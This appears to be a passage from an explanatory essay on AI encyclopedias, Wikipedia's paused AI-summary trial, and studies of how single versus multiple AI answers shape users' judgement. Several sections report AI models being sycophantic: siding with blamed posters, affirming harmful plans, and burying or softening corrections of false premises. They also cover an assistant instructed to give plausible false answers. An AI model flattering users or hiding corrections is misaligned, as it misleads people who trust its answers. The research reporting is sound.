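A direct check of facts gives a less lopsided picture. *LLMpedia* (2026) rated 79.1% of the Grokipedia claims it tested as true, only 1.8% as false, and the rest as neither. For the AI-written encyclopedia its researchers built themselves, 86.0% were true and 0.8% false. The researchers also found articles that mixed up different people, including one that confused a politician with a basketball player and another that blended three people into one. A low overall error rate is little help to people who are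 misdescribed this way. Grokipedia's first article on DiResta falsely said that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election.

Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still credits the site with finding details in obscure corners of the internet, and thinks Wikipedia could learn from it. Volunteers won't search thousands of local newspapers for a minor biography. The ideal might be to have a model find the details and let people argue over which to keep.

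Mistakes in an encyclopedia can also reach people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the search marketing company Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. Many private answers therefore still draw on text that people corrected in public, though the person asking doesn't see the argument behind it.

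### Wikipedia's own trial of AI summaries

In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI summaries at the top of articles. Cohere's Aya model wrote the summaries, and readers had to opt in to see them. Wiggers (2025) reports in *Wikipedia pauses AI-generated summaries pilot after editors protest* that each summary carried a yellow "unverified" label and opened only when the reader clicked on it. The Foundation told 404 Media that it wanted to make complex articles accessible to people with different reading levels and to learn what kind of community moderation would keep humans central.

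Editors objected almost at once, and the Foundation paused the trial. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one editor who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation as a serious source. According to Digital Watch's *Wikipedia halts AI summaries test after backlash*, editors also feared that centralised, unverified text would replace accuracy that people had achieved collaboratively.

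The recession article shows why that worry is reasonable. Its editors had spent a week fighting over one sentence, and the qualification about countries and scholars was part of the settlement. A model asked to simplify the introduction could easily have dropped that qualification, and hurried readers would have seen the version the editors had rejected. The "unverified" label would have warned them to be careful without identifying what was missing.

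But the people who objected were editors, who read dense articles comfortably. Readers who struggle with those articles and might have wanted a summary were much less likely to join the discussion. The participants decided the outcome, as they usually do on Wikipedia.

### What an assistant could borrow

The sourcing rule is the easiest thing to copy. An assistant could link each claim about the tenant's deposit to a source and leave out any claim about how long paint lasts that it can't source. But Grokipedia has many citations, and links alone don't make a source good. Someone who dislikes a claim on Wikipedia has a reason to check the link and complain, while the tenant who has just read that the landlord owes the full $900 doesn't.

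An assistant could also copy the dispute tag by marking the sentence about repainting as contested. On Wikipedia, the tag shows that a particular person objected, and readers can open the talk page to see why. The assistant's tag would show only that the model expected disagreement, unless the assistant could cite the Davis guideline on one side and the newspaper column on the other.

Page histories and talk pages are harder to transfer to an AI assistant because they depend on many people reading the same text. Two tenants who ask about repainting get separate answers, and a correction to one doesn't reach the other. A company could keep a single public answer to a common question and let people revise it. That would work better for a question about deposits in Davis than for one that depends on what a particular child drew on a wall.

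The outsider who makes the decision is the hardest part of this process to replace. On Wikipedia, if Anarchyte had been away that Wednesday, another administrator could have locked the recession page. Grokipedia gave readers a form, a queue and a public log, but only xAI's own system could act on what they wrote, so no other editor could step in when it stopped.

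## What does a single answer do to the reader's judgement?

In a private chat, only the asker can object to a bad answer. But askers tend to like answers that take their side, and they often ask because they don't know enough about the subject to spot a mistake. Recent experiments measure how much an unopposed answer can mislead people, though they rarely compare one answer with several.

### Taking the asker's side

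*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and seven open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The researchers gave them 3,027 requests for everyday advice and 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average.

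The human figure for these posts is 0% only because Cheng and colleagues chose posts with that verdict. Individual commenters may well have defended the poster before the votes went the other way. The study therefore compares one unreviewed answer with the outcome of a public argument. The tenant gives up something close to that outcome by leaving the forum, but the comparison makes individual people look wiser than they are. A Reddit verdict can also be morally wrong, since the voters hear one side of the story and share the norms of a particular online community. The result still held when the researchers used paid online workers' judgements instead.

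For the other prompts, the researchers counted how often a reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = approving replies ÷ (approving replies + disapproving replies)

On everyday advice, the human answers affirmed users 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The human answers came from a select group, writers of top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). On the harmful statements, the models affirmed users 47% of the time on average. The headline finding, that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, matches the plain average of 48, 51 and 47, so these figures seem to be gaps in percentage points. That would put the models' rate on everyday advice at about 87%.

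Those rates are easy to misread because they exclude replies that neither approved nor disapproved. The typical model took an explicit position in only 1,432 of its 6,560 replies to the harmful statements, so it expressed approval in roughly a tenth of all those replies. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how agreeable answers affect readers. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which voters had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had made agreeable or critical. Everyone then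 rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how people who got the agreeable answer differed from those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
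| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People's belief that they were right differed by about two points, one and a half points and one point on the seven-point scale. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

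The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. According to the preprint, the researchers steered people towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly because beliefs about these are easier to shift. Someone with a settled view of a serious family quarrel might change less. The researchers also took all their measurements straight after the conversation, so they couldn't tell whether anybody went on to apologise.

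Participants rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use the same model again. Their trust in the model's ability and integrity was 6% to 9% higher. Many described an agreeable model as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed them, and the more objective people thought the adviser was, the more its agreement swayed them. On a housing forum, landlords and bystanders also vote on the reply that flatters the tenant, but in a private chat only the tenant can rate it. Cheng and colleagues warn that companies that train models on such ratings will tend to get more flattering ones.

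The damage doesn't seem to depend on AI authorship. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted it more and rated it higher, but it changed their judgement no more than the same text did when participants thought it came from an AI. A tenant who phones an indulgent friend may therefore be no better off than one who asks a chatbot.

The experiments also don't show how much a second opinion would help, because they varied how agreeable the reply was, not how many replies people read. Nobody saw an agreeable reply with a critical one below it. There was no neutral reply for comparison either, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people humbler rather than agreement making them surer.

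### Are newer models less agreeable?

Most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested are now out of date. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), Klem and Peters tested four later ones. They asked each model the same questions through its public chat window and through its API, the connection software developers use. Nearly all earlier research on sycophancy relied on APIs, so it may not describe what ordinary users see.

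Klem and Peters used 1,000 Reddit posts where voters had blamed the poster. They scored the replies for validating the poster's feelings or behaviour, softening criticism, and accepting the poster's framing of events. They also took 1,000 other conflicts, each in two versions, one from each party's point of view, and asked the model for only a verdict on each version. Verdicts that clear both parties of blame contradict each other. The table combines all four tests.

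| Model | Sycophantic in the chat window | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These rates can't be compared with the earlier 51% to show a trend, because they measure different things. Softening a criticism is often just good manners, but the results of the test with two versions are harder to excuse. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 43.0% of the conflicts in its chat window and in 82.3% through the API. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat window than through the API.

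If the tenant and the landlord each ask an assistant about the $900, both may end up believing they are right, and neither will see the other's answer. On the forum, they would have met in the same thread. Asking again is unlikely to expose the problem. When Klem and Peters entered the conflicts in the chat windows three times, in fresh conversations, all three results matched 91.4% of the time. However, the models could reply only with a verdict. In a normal conversation, they might have explained that both sides had a point.

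Other measurements are more reassuring. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored 8,830 responses from several generations of Gemini models and described the average level of sycophancy as low. More sycophantic responses tended to score worse for truthfulness (a correlation of 0.40), but the same AI judge gave both scores at once, so one may have influenced the other. Results also depend heavily on the test used. Klem and Peters point out that one benchmark ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models and another ranked it the least. Companies have also released newer models since these studies. The evidence shows that sycophancy persisted into 2026, but not whether it has risen or fallen.

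### Missing a factual mistake

Whether code works is easier to settle than who was in the wrong in a quarrel. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. That figure is out of date because models have become far more accurate.

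Their test of readers may be less out of date. Twelve programmers, most of them students, spent 20 minutes judging pairs of answers to Stack Overflow questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. They knew their job was to look for errors, and they could search the web and run the code, but they still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve attributed this to ChatGPT's thorough, logical-sounding explanations. Familiarity with the topic made no significant difference, though a group of twelve is too small to rule one out.

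The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. The 77% overstates the problem, because the researchers had picked eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had got wrong. Four of the programmers said they looked for errors by checking which of the two answers made more sense, a comparison that someone with a single answer can't make.

Most people who use an assistant aren't looking for errors. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) studied this more ordinary situation by asking 917 people questions about news and history, such as the 2025 Louvre robbery, and giving them short videos that contained the answers. Some participants had only the videos. Others could also question an assistant, built on Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the same videos. For one group, the researchers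 instructed the assistant to answer properly for two rounds and then give plausible but false answers in the third.

The honest assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points among people who skipped the relevant part of the video. When the assistant gave false answers, people who had skipped that part got only about 20% of their answers right, while people who had watched it scored only 5 to 9 points lower than those with no assistant. Average confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 throughout, so people with wrong answers felt roughly as sure as everyone else.

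People could have checked the assistant's answers, since the videos were on the same screen. When the assistant gave honest answers, people asked it and then checked the video for 7.9% of questions about the shorter videos and 9.9% of questions about the longer ones. When it gave false answers, these shares rose only to 15.7% and 13.8%. People also relied on the assistant more over the rounds.

Møller and colleagues planted the mistakes, so their study can't show how often assistants are wrong in normal use. The participants also chose whether to watch, and those who did may already have been more careful. It was reasonable to trust an assistant that had been right for two rounds, because checking takes time and finds mistakes less often when the assistant is more accurate.

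Suppose 2% of an assistant's answers about deposits are wrong, a wrong answer costs the tenant $900, and half an hour of checking catches 80% of mistakes. Checking then saves the tenant $14.40 on average (0.02 × 0.8 × $900), and many people would reasonably not bother. If 100 tenants read the same answer on a forum and all see any correction, one person's half hour saves them a total of $1,440 on average. Because better assistants make fewer mistakes, private users have less reason to look for the ones that remain.

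### When the asker brings the mistake

Sometimes the mistake is in the question. Commenters used to deal with this too, like the forum reader who asked whether the tenant's walls were damaged. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how assistants handle such mistakes. The researchers turned wrong options from exam questions into false statements, such as that sunspots increase every hundred years. They presented these to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

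Some prompts asked directly whether the false statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms for an exam topic or a professor asked for academic papers, and mentioned the statement in passing. The models objected in some form in 65.3% of their replies to the students and professors, which left about a third of the false statements unchallenged. Most models objected more often when asked directly, so in the other replies they had often failed to use knowledge they had. They also deferred more to a statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

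Many of the objections were easy to miss. Replies averaged 46.7 lines, and the objection usually took up two or three. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that objected contained a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The rest relied on hints, such as calling a claim "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of replies (60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), the model mixed its objection with praise or agreement, and the agreement tended to come first.

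The researchers recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the accuracy of five false statements, read a model's reply to each, and rated the statements again. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers asked people to pick out search terms from the replies, much as a real student would. Among English speakers, 46.7% of the final ratings marked the statement as inaccurate after a plain refutation, compared with 28.7% after only a hint. The German figures were similar, at 43.8% and 28.6%. Even a plain refutation therefore left more than half of the ratings uncorrected in both groups. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that combined agreement with a hint significantly corrected beliefs.

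A tenant might write, "Landlords can never charge for repainting, so help me word a demand for the full $900." An assistant could write an excellent letter and mention in the fourth paragraph of its reply that damage may be treated differently. A scorer would count that as a correction, but the tenant might send the letter without reading that paragraph. On a forum, the correction would probably arrive as a short message from someone with no interest in helping write the letter. But the study didn't test human commenters, and readers miss commenters' corrections too, as the hidden comments on Stack Overflow show.

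The researchers also tried a simple fix: starting the models' replies with "Wait a minute" and letting them continue from there. The models then objected more often, in some cases as often as when the prompt asked directly whether the statement was true, but they also objected to some true statements. Users can get much of the same benefit by asking "Is this true?", but they have to doubt the statement first.

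### What one dissenter can do

The best-known evidence that a single dissenting voice can change people's judgement comes from experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Groups of seven to nine male students compared the lengths of lines. All but one had instructions to agree on an obviously wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds, and the one real subject heard most of them answer before his turn. People judging the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 subjects who faced a unanimous group gave its wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

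Asch then gave the subject an ally who answered correctly. Errors fell to a quarter of their former level, or about 9%. When the ally switched to the majority after six rounds, errors returned to almost the level they reached without an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room instead.

The dissenter reduced errors even when he was wrong. In another version, he chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's, and errors still fell to 9%. When his answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's, errors fell by only about a third. Disagreement by itself seems to have made it easier for people to trust what they saw.

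Later researchers have mostly confirmed that unanimous groups sway people, although the strength of the effect varies. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when people were paid for correct answers. When the questions were about political opinions instead of lines, 38% of responses followed the group. They also cite a review of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25%. Franzen and Wöhner, in *The Limits of Conformity*, report nearly as much conformity among 201 members of the general public, and more when the group appeared to have high status.

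However, a British replication in 1980 found almost no conformity, according to *Asch Conformity Experiment* on the teaching site Simply Psychology. In Asch's own results, people resisted the group about two times in three. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* argues that this independence deserves far more attention. It also reports that people disagreed with the majority 95% of the time when more than 80% of the group, but not all of it, agreed on the wrong answer. Franzen and Mader used only unanimous groups, so their replication supports Asch's finding about pressure but does not test his finding about allies.

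Asch's experiments are a poor match for a chat, because his subjects answered aloud in front of strangers and the tenant reads alone. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists experiments in which people conformed more in public than in private, and more face to face than over a computer. In one 2021 experiment, people conformed more to an assistant with a human voice than to one that used text. An assistant is also only one source. Asch's subjects erred just 3.6% of the time when a single person contradicted them, and most of the effect required a majority of three.

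Yet in the video experiment, a lone assistant misled most of the people who had skipped the relevant footage. The most likely explanation is that they had nothing to check its answer against, whereas Asch's subjects could see the lines. Participants who had watched the footage could compare the answer with what they had seen, much as Asch's subjects could, and they too mostly resisted a single wrong voice. On this reading, private users follow a wrong answer mainly because they lack information, and social pressure has little to do with it. A dissenter would help them most by giving them a fact they lack, such as the Davis guideline.

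The dissenter would also have a harder job than Asch's ally, who only had to back up what the subject already believed. A tenant who has just read that the landlord owes the full $900 has no hidden doubts for an ally to encourage, so the dissenter would have to disagree with both the tenant and the assistant. Experiments on debate and consultancy are closer to this situation, because they compare two AI advisers who argue for opposite answers with one who argues unopposed. Asch's result with the wildly wrong dissenter still raises the possibility that two conflicting answers could make people think for themselves even when neither is right. But his subjects only had to look at the lines again, while the tenant would have to look up the rules on repainting.

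## Does it help to show several AI answers instead of one?

An assistant can write a second answer to the tenant's question in seconds. A second answer helps only if it differs from the first when the first is wrong, and if the tenant can work out which to believe.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Samples differ because the model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to choose less probable tokens, and at a temperature of zero the software always chooses the most probable one. Early choices matter because the model builds on what it has already written. A reply that opens with "No, your landlord can't" will probably continue with arguments for the tenant, while one that opens with "It depends" may discuss how many years the paint had left.

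Bradley (2024) points out in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* that a good model's answers don't always fall mostly on the correct one, though one would expect them to.

Most answers are fairly stable. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgements about healthcare, put each question to 19 model configurations ten times. The typical configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. Web search can add variation, probably because the model may find different pages each time. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that, on a test of social bias, a chat window answered 14.7% of questions inconsistently without search and 21.2% with it. On a safety test, however, search reduced inconsistency from 12.3% to 8.4%.

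Answers can also vary without any of them being wrong. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that a model's security advice can be high-quality and still change from one run to the next. There may well be several sound ways to protect an account, but according to the study, conflicting guidance could confuse people and make them less careful.

### Sampling behind the scenes

Software can use the variation among AI answers without showing it to anyone. In self-consistency, a method from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2023), the software generates many responses to one question and keeps the most common final answer. This suits arithmetic problems, which have one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so the mistakes tend to differ from one another.

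A majority vote strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer. Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The majority of three samples is right 78% of the time if each sample has a 70% chance of being right, but only 22% of the time if each has a 30% chance, which is worse than using a single sample.

Counting votes is harder when the answers are whole paragraphs, since two replies can use different words to give the same advice. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their software groups samples that mean the same thing and then measures how widely the samples spread across the groups:

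semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of samples in each group, and the sum covers all the groups. If ten samples about the deposit all favour the tenant, the score is 0. If eight favour the tenant and two say the landlord can charge something, it is 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. A high score is a sign that the model may be making its answer up. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, for instance because its training data contained the same mistake.

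An assistant could respond to a high score by searching the web, declining to answer or adding a warning. The tenant might then get a better answer or a note of doubt, but would still have no alternative to weigh. If the assistant shows the samples instead, the tenant can see the case for each side but has more to read.

Two samples chosen at random would often agree, so showing both would add little. If eight of ten samples favored the tenant and two favored the landlord, a random pair would disagree only 36% of the time. An assistant could instead group the ten samples by the side they favor and show one from each group. It should also show the counts, or the tenant might take an eight-to-two split for an even one. The counts would reflect only how the model tends to answer, not the opinions of actual landlords and tenants.

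### What another sample can expose

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions. On 150 of them it gives the same wrong answer every time. On another 100 it is equally likely to be right or wrong, and on the remaining 750 it is always right. Its first answer will be wrong on about 200 questions: the 150 it always gets wrong, plus about half of the 100.

Suppose the assistant shows everyone a second sample. On the 150 hopeless questions, the second answer repeats the mistake. Of the 50 uncertain questions where the first answer was wrong, the second is right on 25, so the reader sees a conflict that exposes the error. But of the 50 uncertain questions where the first answer was right, the second is wrong on 25, which casts doubt on a correct answer.

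More samples expose more errors, up to a point. These are the averages:

| Samples shown | Wrong first answers exposed | Right first answers put in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 49.9 | 49.9 |

Showing more samples can expose at most 50 of the 200 errors. When two samples disagree, the reader also can't tell from the disagreement which answer to drop, because the first answer is right in half of these cases. Taking a majority vote wouldn't help, since the majority on these questions is also right only half the time.

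A tenant who asks twice and gets the same answer learns very little about whether it is correct. The two samples agree on 950 questions and share a wrong answer on 175 of them, an error rate of 18.4%, compared with 20% for single answers.

The benefit depends on how many of the model's mistakes vary from one answer to the next. If a model always got 50 questions wrong and got another 300 wrong half the time, about 200 of its first answers would be wrong. A second answer to each question would expose about 75 of those mistakes, and further answers would expose up to 150. Showing several answers is therefore more useful for catching guesses than for catching misconceptions. For example, the assistant that had never taken account of the Davis guideline might leave it out ten times in a row.

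### Reading two or three passages

The best-known test of showing people several AI answers is an online experiment by Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*. They first repeated and rephrased questions to see how ChatGPT's answers differed. Most often only the wording changed, but sometimes the main answer did.

The researchers asked 252 people in the US and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct answer was the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. Each participant then read one, two or three AI-written passages, some of which named the United Kingdom and some Germany. Afterwards, participants answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's ability.

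People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI lower. Their average comprehension scores were about the same as other people's. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct, conflicting passages were associated with slightly higher comprehension scores, by 0.13 standard deviations. This gain held for people who read two passages, but the effect was not significant for people who read three.

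The "comprehension" score partly measures whether readers ended up with the right facts. Someone who read only passages about Germany and faithfully answered "Germany" lost a mark, so the score doesn't fully separate careful reading from the luck of getting a correct passage.

Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were too much to read, so people skimmed them or went with the majority. One participant felt confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages". Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, though neither quality is a good guide to which country has won the most Nobel prizes.

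Lee and colleagues also counted how many people gave up their original answer to follow the AI. Combining their figures shows what a dissenting passage did:

| Passages | Started wrong, switched to a correct majority | Started right, switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the same answer | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The dissenting passage kept about as many people from following a correct majority as from following a wrong one. Readers became less willing to follow the AI, but not noticeably better at judging when to follow it. These percentages are rough because the groups are small and the people whose passages all agreed include some who read only one passage.

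The experiment used only one question. The researchers edited text from GPT-3.5, now a very old model, so that the passages differed only in the main answer and its supporting details. Participants couldn't search for more information. A tenant who saw two answers conflict could look up the City of Davis guideline, and might benefit more from the warning.

Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is more than 90% accurate and two when it is less accurate. They worry that a second answer from a very accurate model mostly adds a chance to learn something false. But in their own simulation, the advantage of two passages for comprehension grew as accuracy rose. Current assistants are probably more than 90% accurate on many everyday questions, but users can't easily tell which ones.

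### When an answer contradicts itself

A single reply can also contradict itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta that was wrong half the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

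People agreed with the wrong answer about 73% of the time when it had no explanation and 83.3% of the time when it had a consistent one. When the explanation contradicted itself, they still agreed 69.7% of the time. A visible contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the extra trust that an explanation added.

The researchers didn't plan these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. No explanation for a correct answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also have put people off a right answer, as the dissenting Nobel passage did.

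In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then asked them to try the same questions again with follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". People changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and some said they were more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer. The results from the 1,000 questions suggest this is a mistake, since a model can repeat an error as easily as a fact.

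Links to sources worked about as well as contradictions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78.2% of people agreed with it, compared with 68.2% when it included three links. People opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. After a wrong answer, they got 37.0% of the questions right when they opened a link and 24.2% when they didn't. That difference may exist only because more careful people click more, but a second answer could at least give the tenant a reason to open the links.

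### Does a dissenting AI make people wiser?

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) later tested larger panels more thoroughly in *More Isn't Always Better*, showing people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each of the 260 participants in the main study made 50 predictions about whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They predicted on their own first, then saw the advice and made a final choice.

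People did better with answers from three AIs than from one on two of the three tasks. On incomes, they were right 73.7% of the time with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On speed dating, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five AIs gave no further benefit.

The "AIs" were simple prediction programs, each right in 70% of cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Some of the improvement probably came from arithmetic, because the majority of three such programs should be right more often than one alone. But Tsuchiya and Baba also recorded what happened when a person's first prediction differed from the majority's, and how much a dissenting AI changed it. These are the averages for panels of three:

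| Task | Panel | Switched to a correct majority | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Two against one | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Two against one | 31% | 75% |
| Speed dating | Unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Speed dating | Two against one | 37% | 65% |

As in the Nobel experiment, a dissenting answer helped people stand by a right answer but also stopped many from correcting a wrong one. When people started out disagreeing with the majority, their final accuracy was no higher with a split panel than with a unanimous one. Dissent also lowered people's confidence. Split panels still left people more accurate than they had been before seeing any advice, although a three-to-two split among five AIs produced no significant gain.

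*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found much the same in an experiment that split an AI's advice by the type of data behind it. The four ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice. Making people more cautious still helps when the AI is often wrong, but when it is usually right, they will reject more good answers than bad ones as a result.

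People can learn to choose better between AI answers. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams got 42.8% of questions right on their own and 81.7% after seeing the AIs' answers. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have scored 59.4%, and always picking the better one would have scored 77.6%. As the tournaments went on, the teams improved at choosing the right AI when the two disagreed, from 27.1% of the time to 75.0%.

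These players were keen, talked the answers over with teammates, and saw how each AI performed from round to round. The tenant has nobody to talk to and may wait weeks to learn whether the advice about the $900 was good.

Even the trivia players relied heavily on agreement. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Agreement from just one AI could be just as harmful. Teams that started with a wrong answer usually switched if an AI offered the right one. But when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

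That is worrying for the tenant, who already hopes to get all the money back. If one answer promises the full $900 and the other mentions the child's drawing on the wall, the tenant has a motive to believe the first and what looks like a second opinion to support it. On a forum, the landlord who disagreed could have replied again.

The right answer may also be missing from the pair. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's top two candidate answers to questions where the model had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully raise it on the 76 the model had answered incorrectly, where people most need a correction.

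### How many voices are ten answers worth?

Ten replies on a forum are worth less than ten separate opinions if everyone has read the same article. Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, then:

effective number of voices = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The formula is based on how much averaging the estimates reduces their error. Ten answers count as ten if their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), and as one if their errors are identical (*r* = 1). With *r* = 0.5, ten answers count as about 1.8, and even a million would count as no more than two.

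The imaginary assistant with 1,000 questions does worse. Because most of its errors recur every time, the correlation between the errors in any two of its samples is about 0.84, so ten samples provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. The formula is exact for averages of numbers and only a rough guide for written advice, but it shows why many matching answers can provide little more evidence than one.

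Asking one person twice also helps less than asking two people. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as asking another person, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

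The delay probably helped because people had partly forgotten their first guess and drew on different memories. Starting a new conversation removes the first answer from the assistant's context but doesn't change the model. Waiting three weeks would therefore make little difference unless the company had updated the model or the assistant had found new web pages.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

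Asking a different company's model seems closer to asking another person. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong, so that shared right answers wouldn't inflate the result.

On a leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

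Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will look as if they share an error, and this will happen most often with strong models. The 60% isn't a correlation either, so it can't be used directly in the formula for effective voices. But it does show that a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Asking a second strong model can still be worthwhile, because strong models make fewer mistakes.

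In the Colombian law benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Someone who saw all 15 answers would therefore nearly always see the right one, though sometimes only because a weak model had guessed correctly. Recognising it would be harder, especially when most of the other models gave the same tempting wrong answer. Picking the best model in advance would work better than voting, but the researchers could identify that model only because they had the answer key.

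Exam questions don't cover requests that have many good answers, such as ideas for a letter to the landlord. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests and scored the replies' similarity on a scale where 1 means the same. The average similarity between replies from a single model was above 0.8 for 79% of the requests. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced an identical motto for a social media page.

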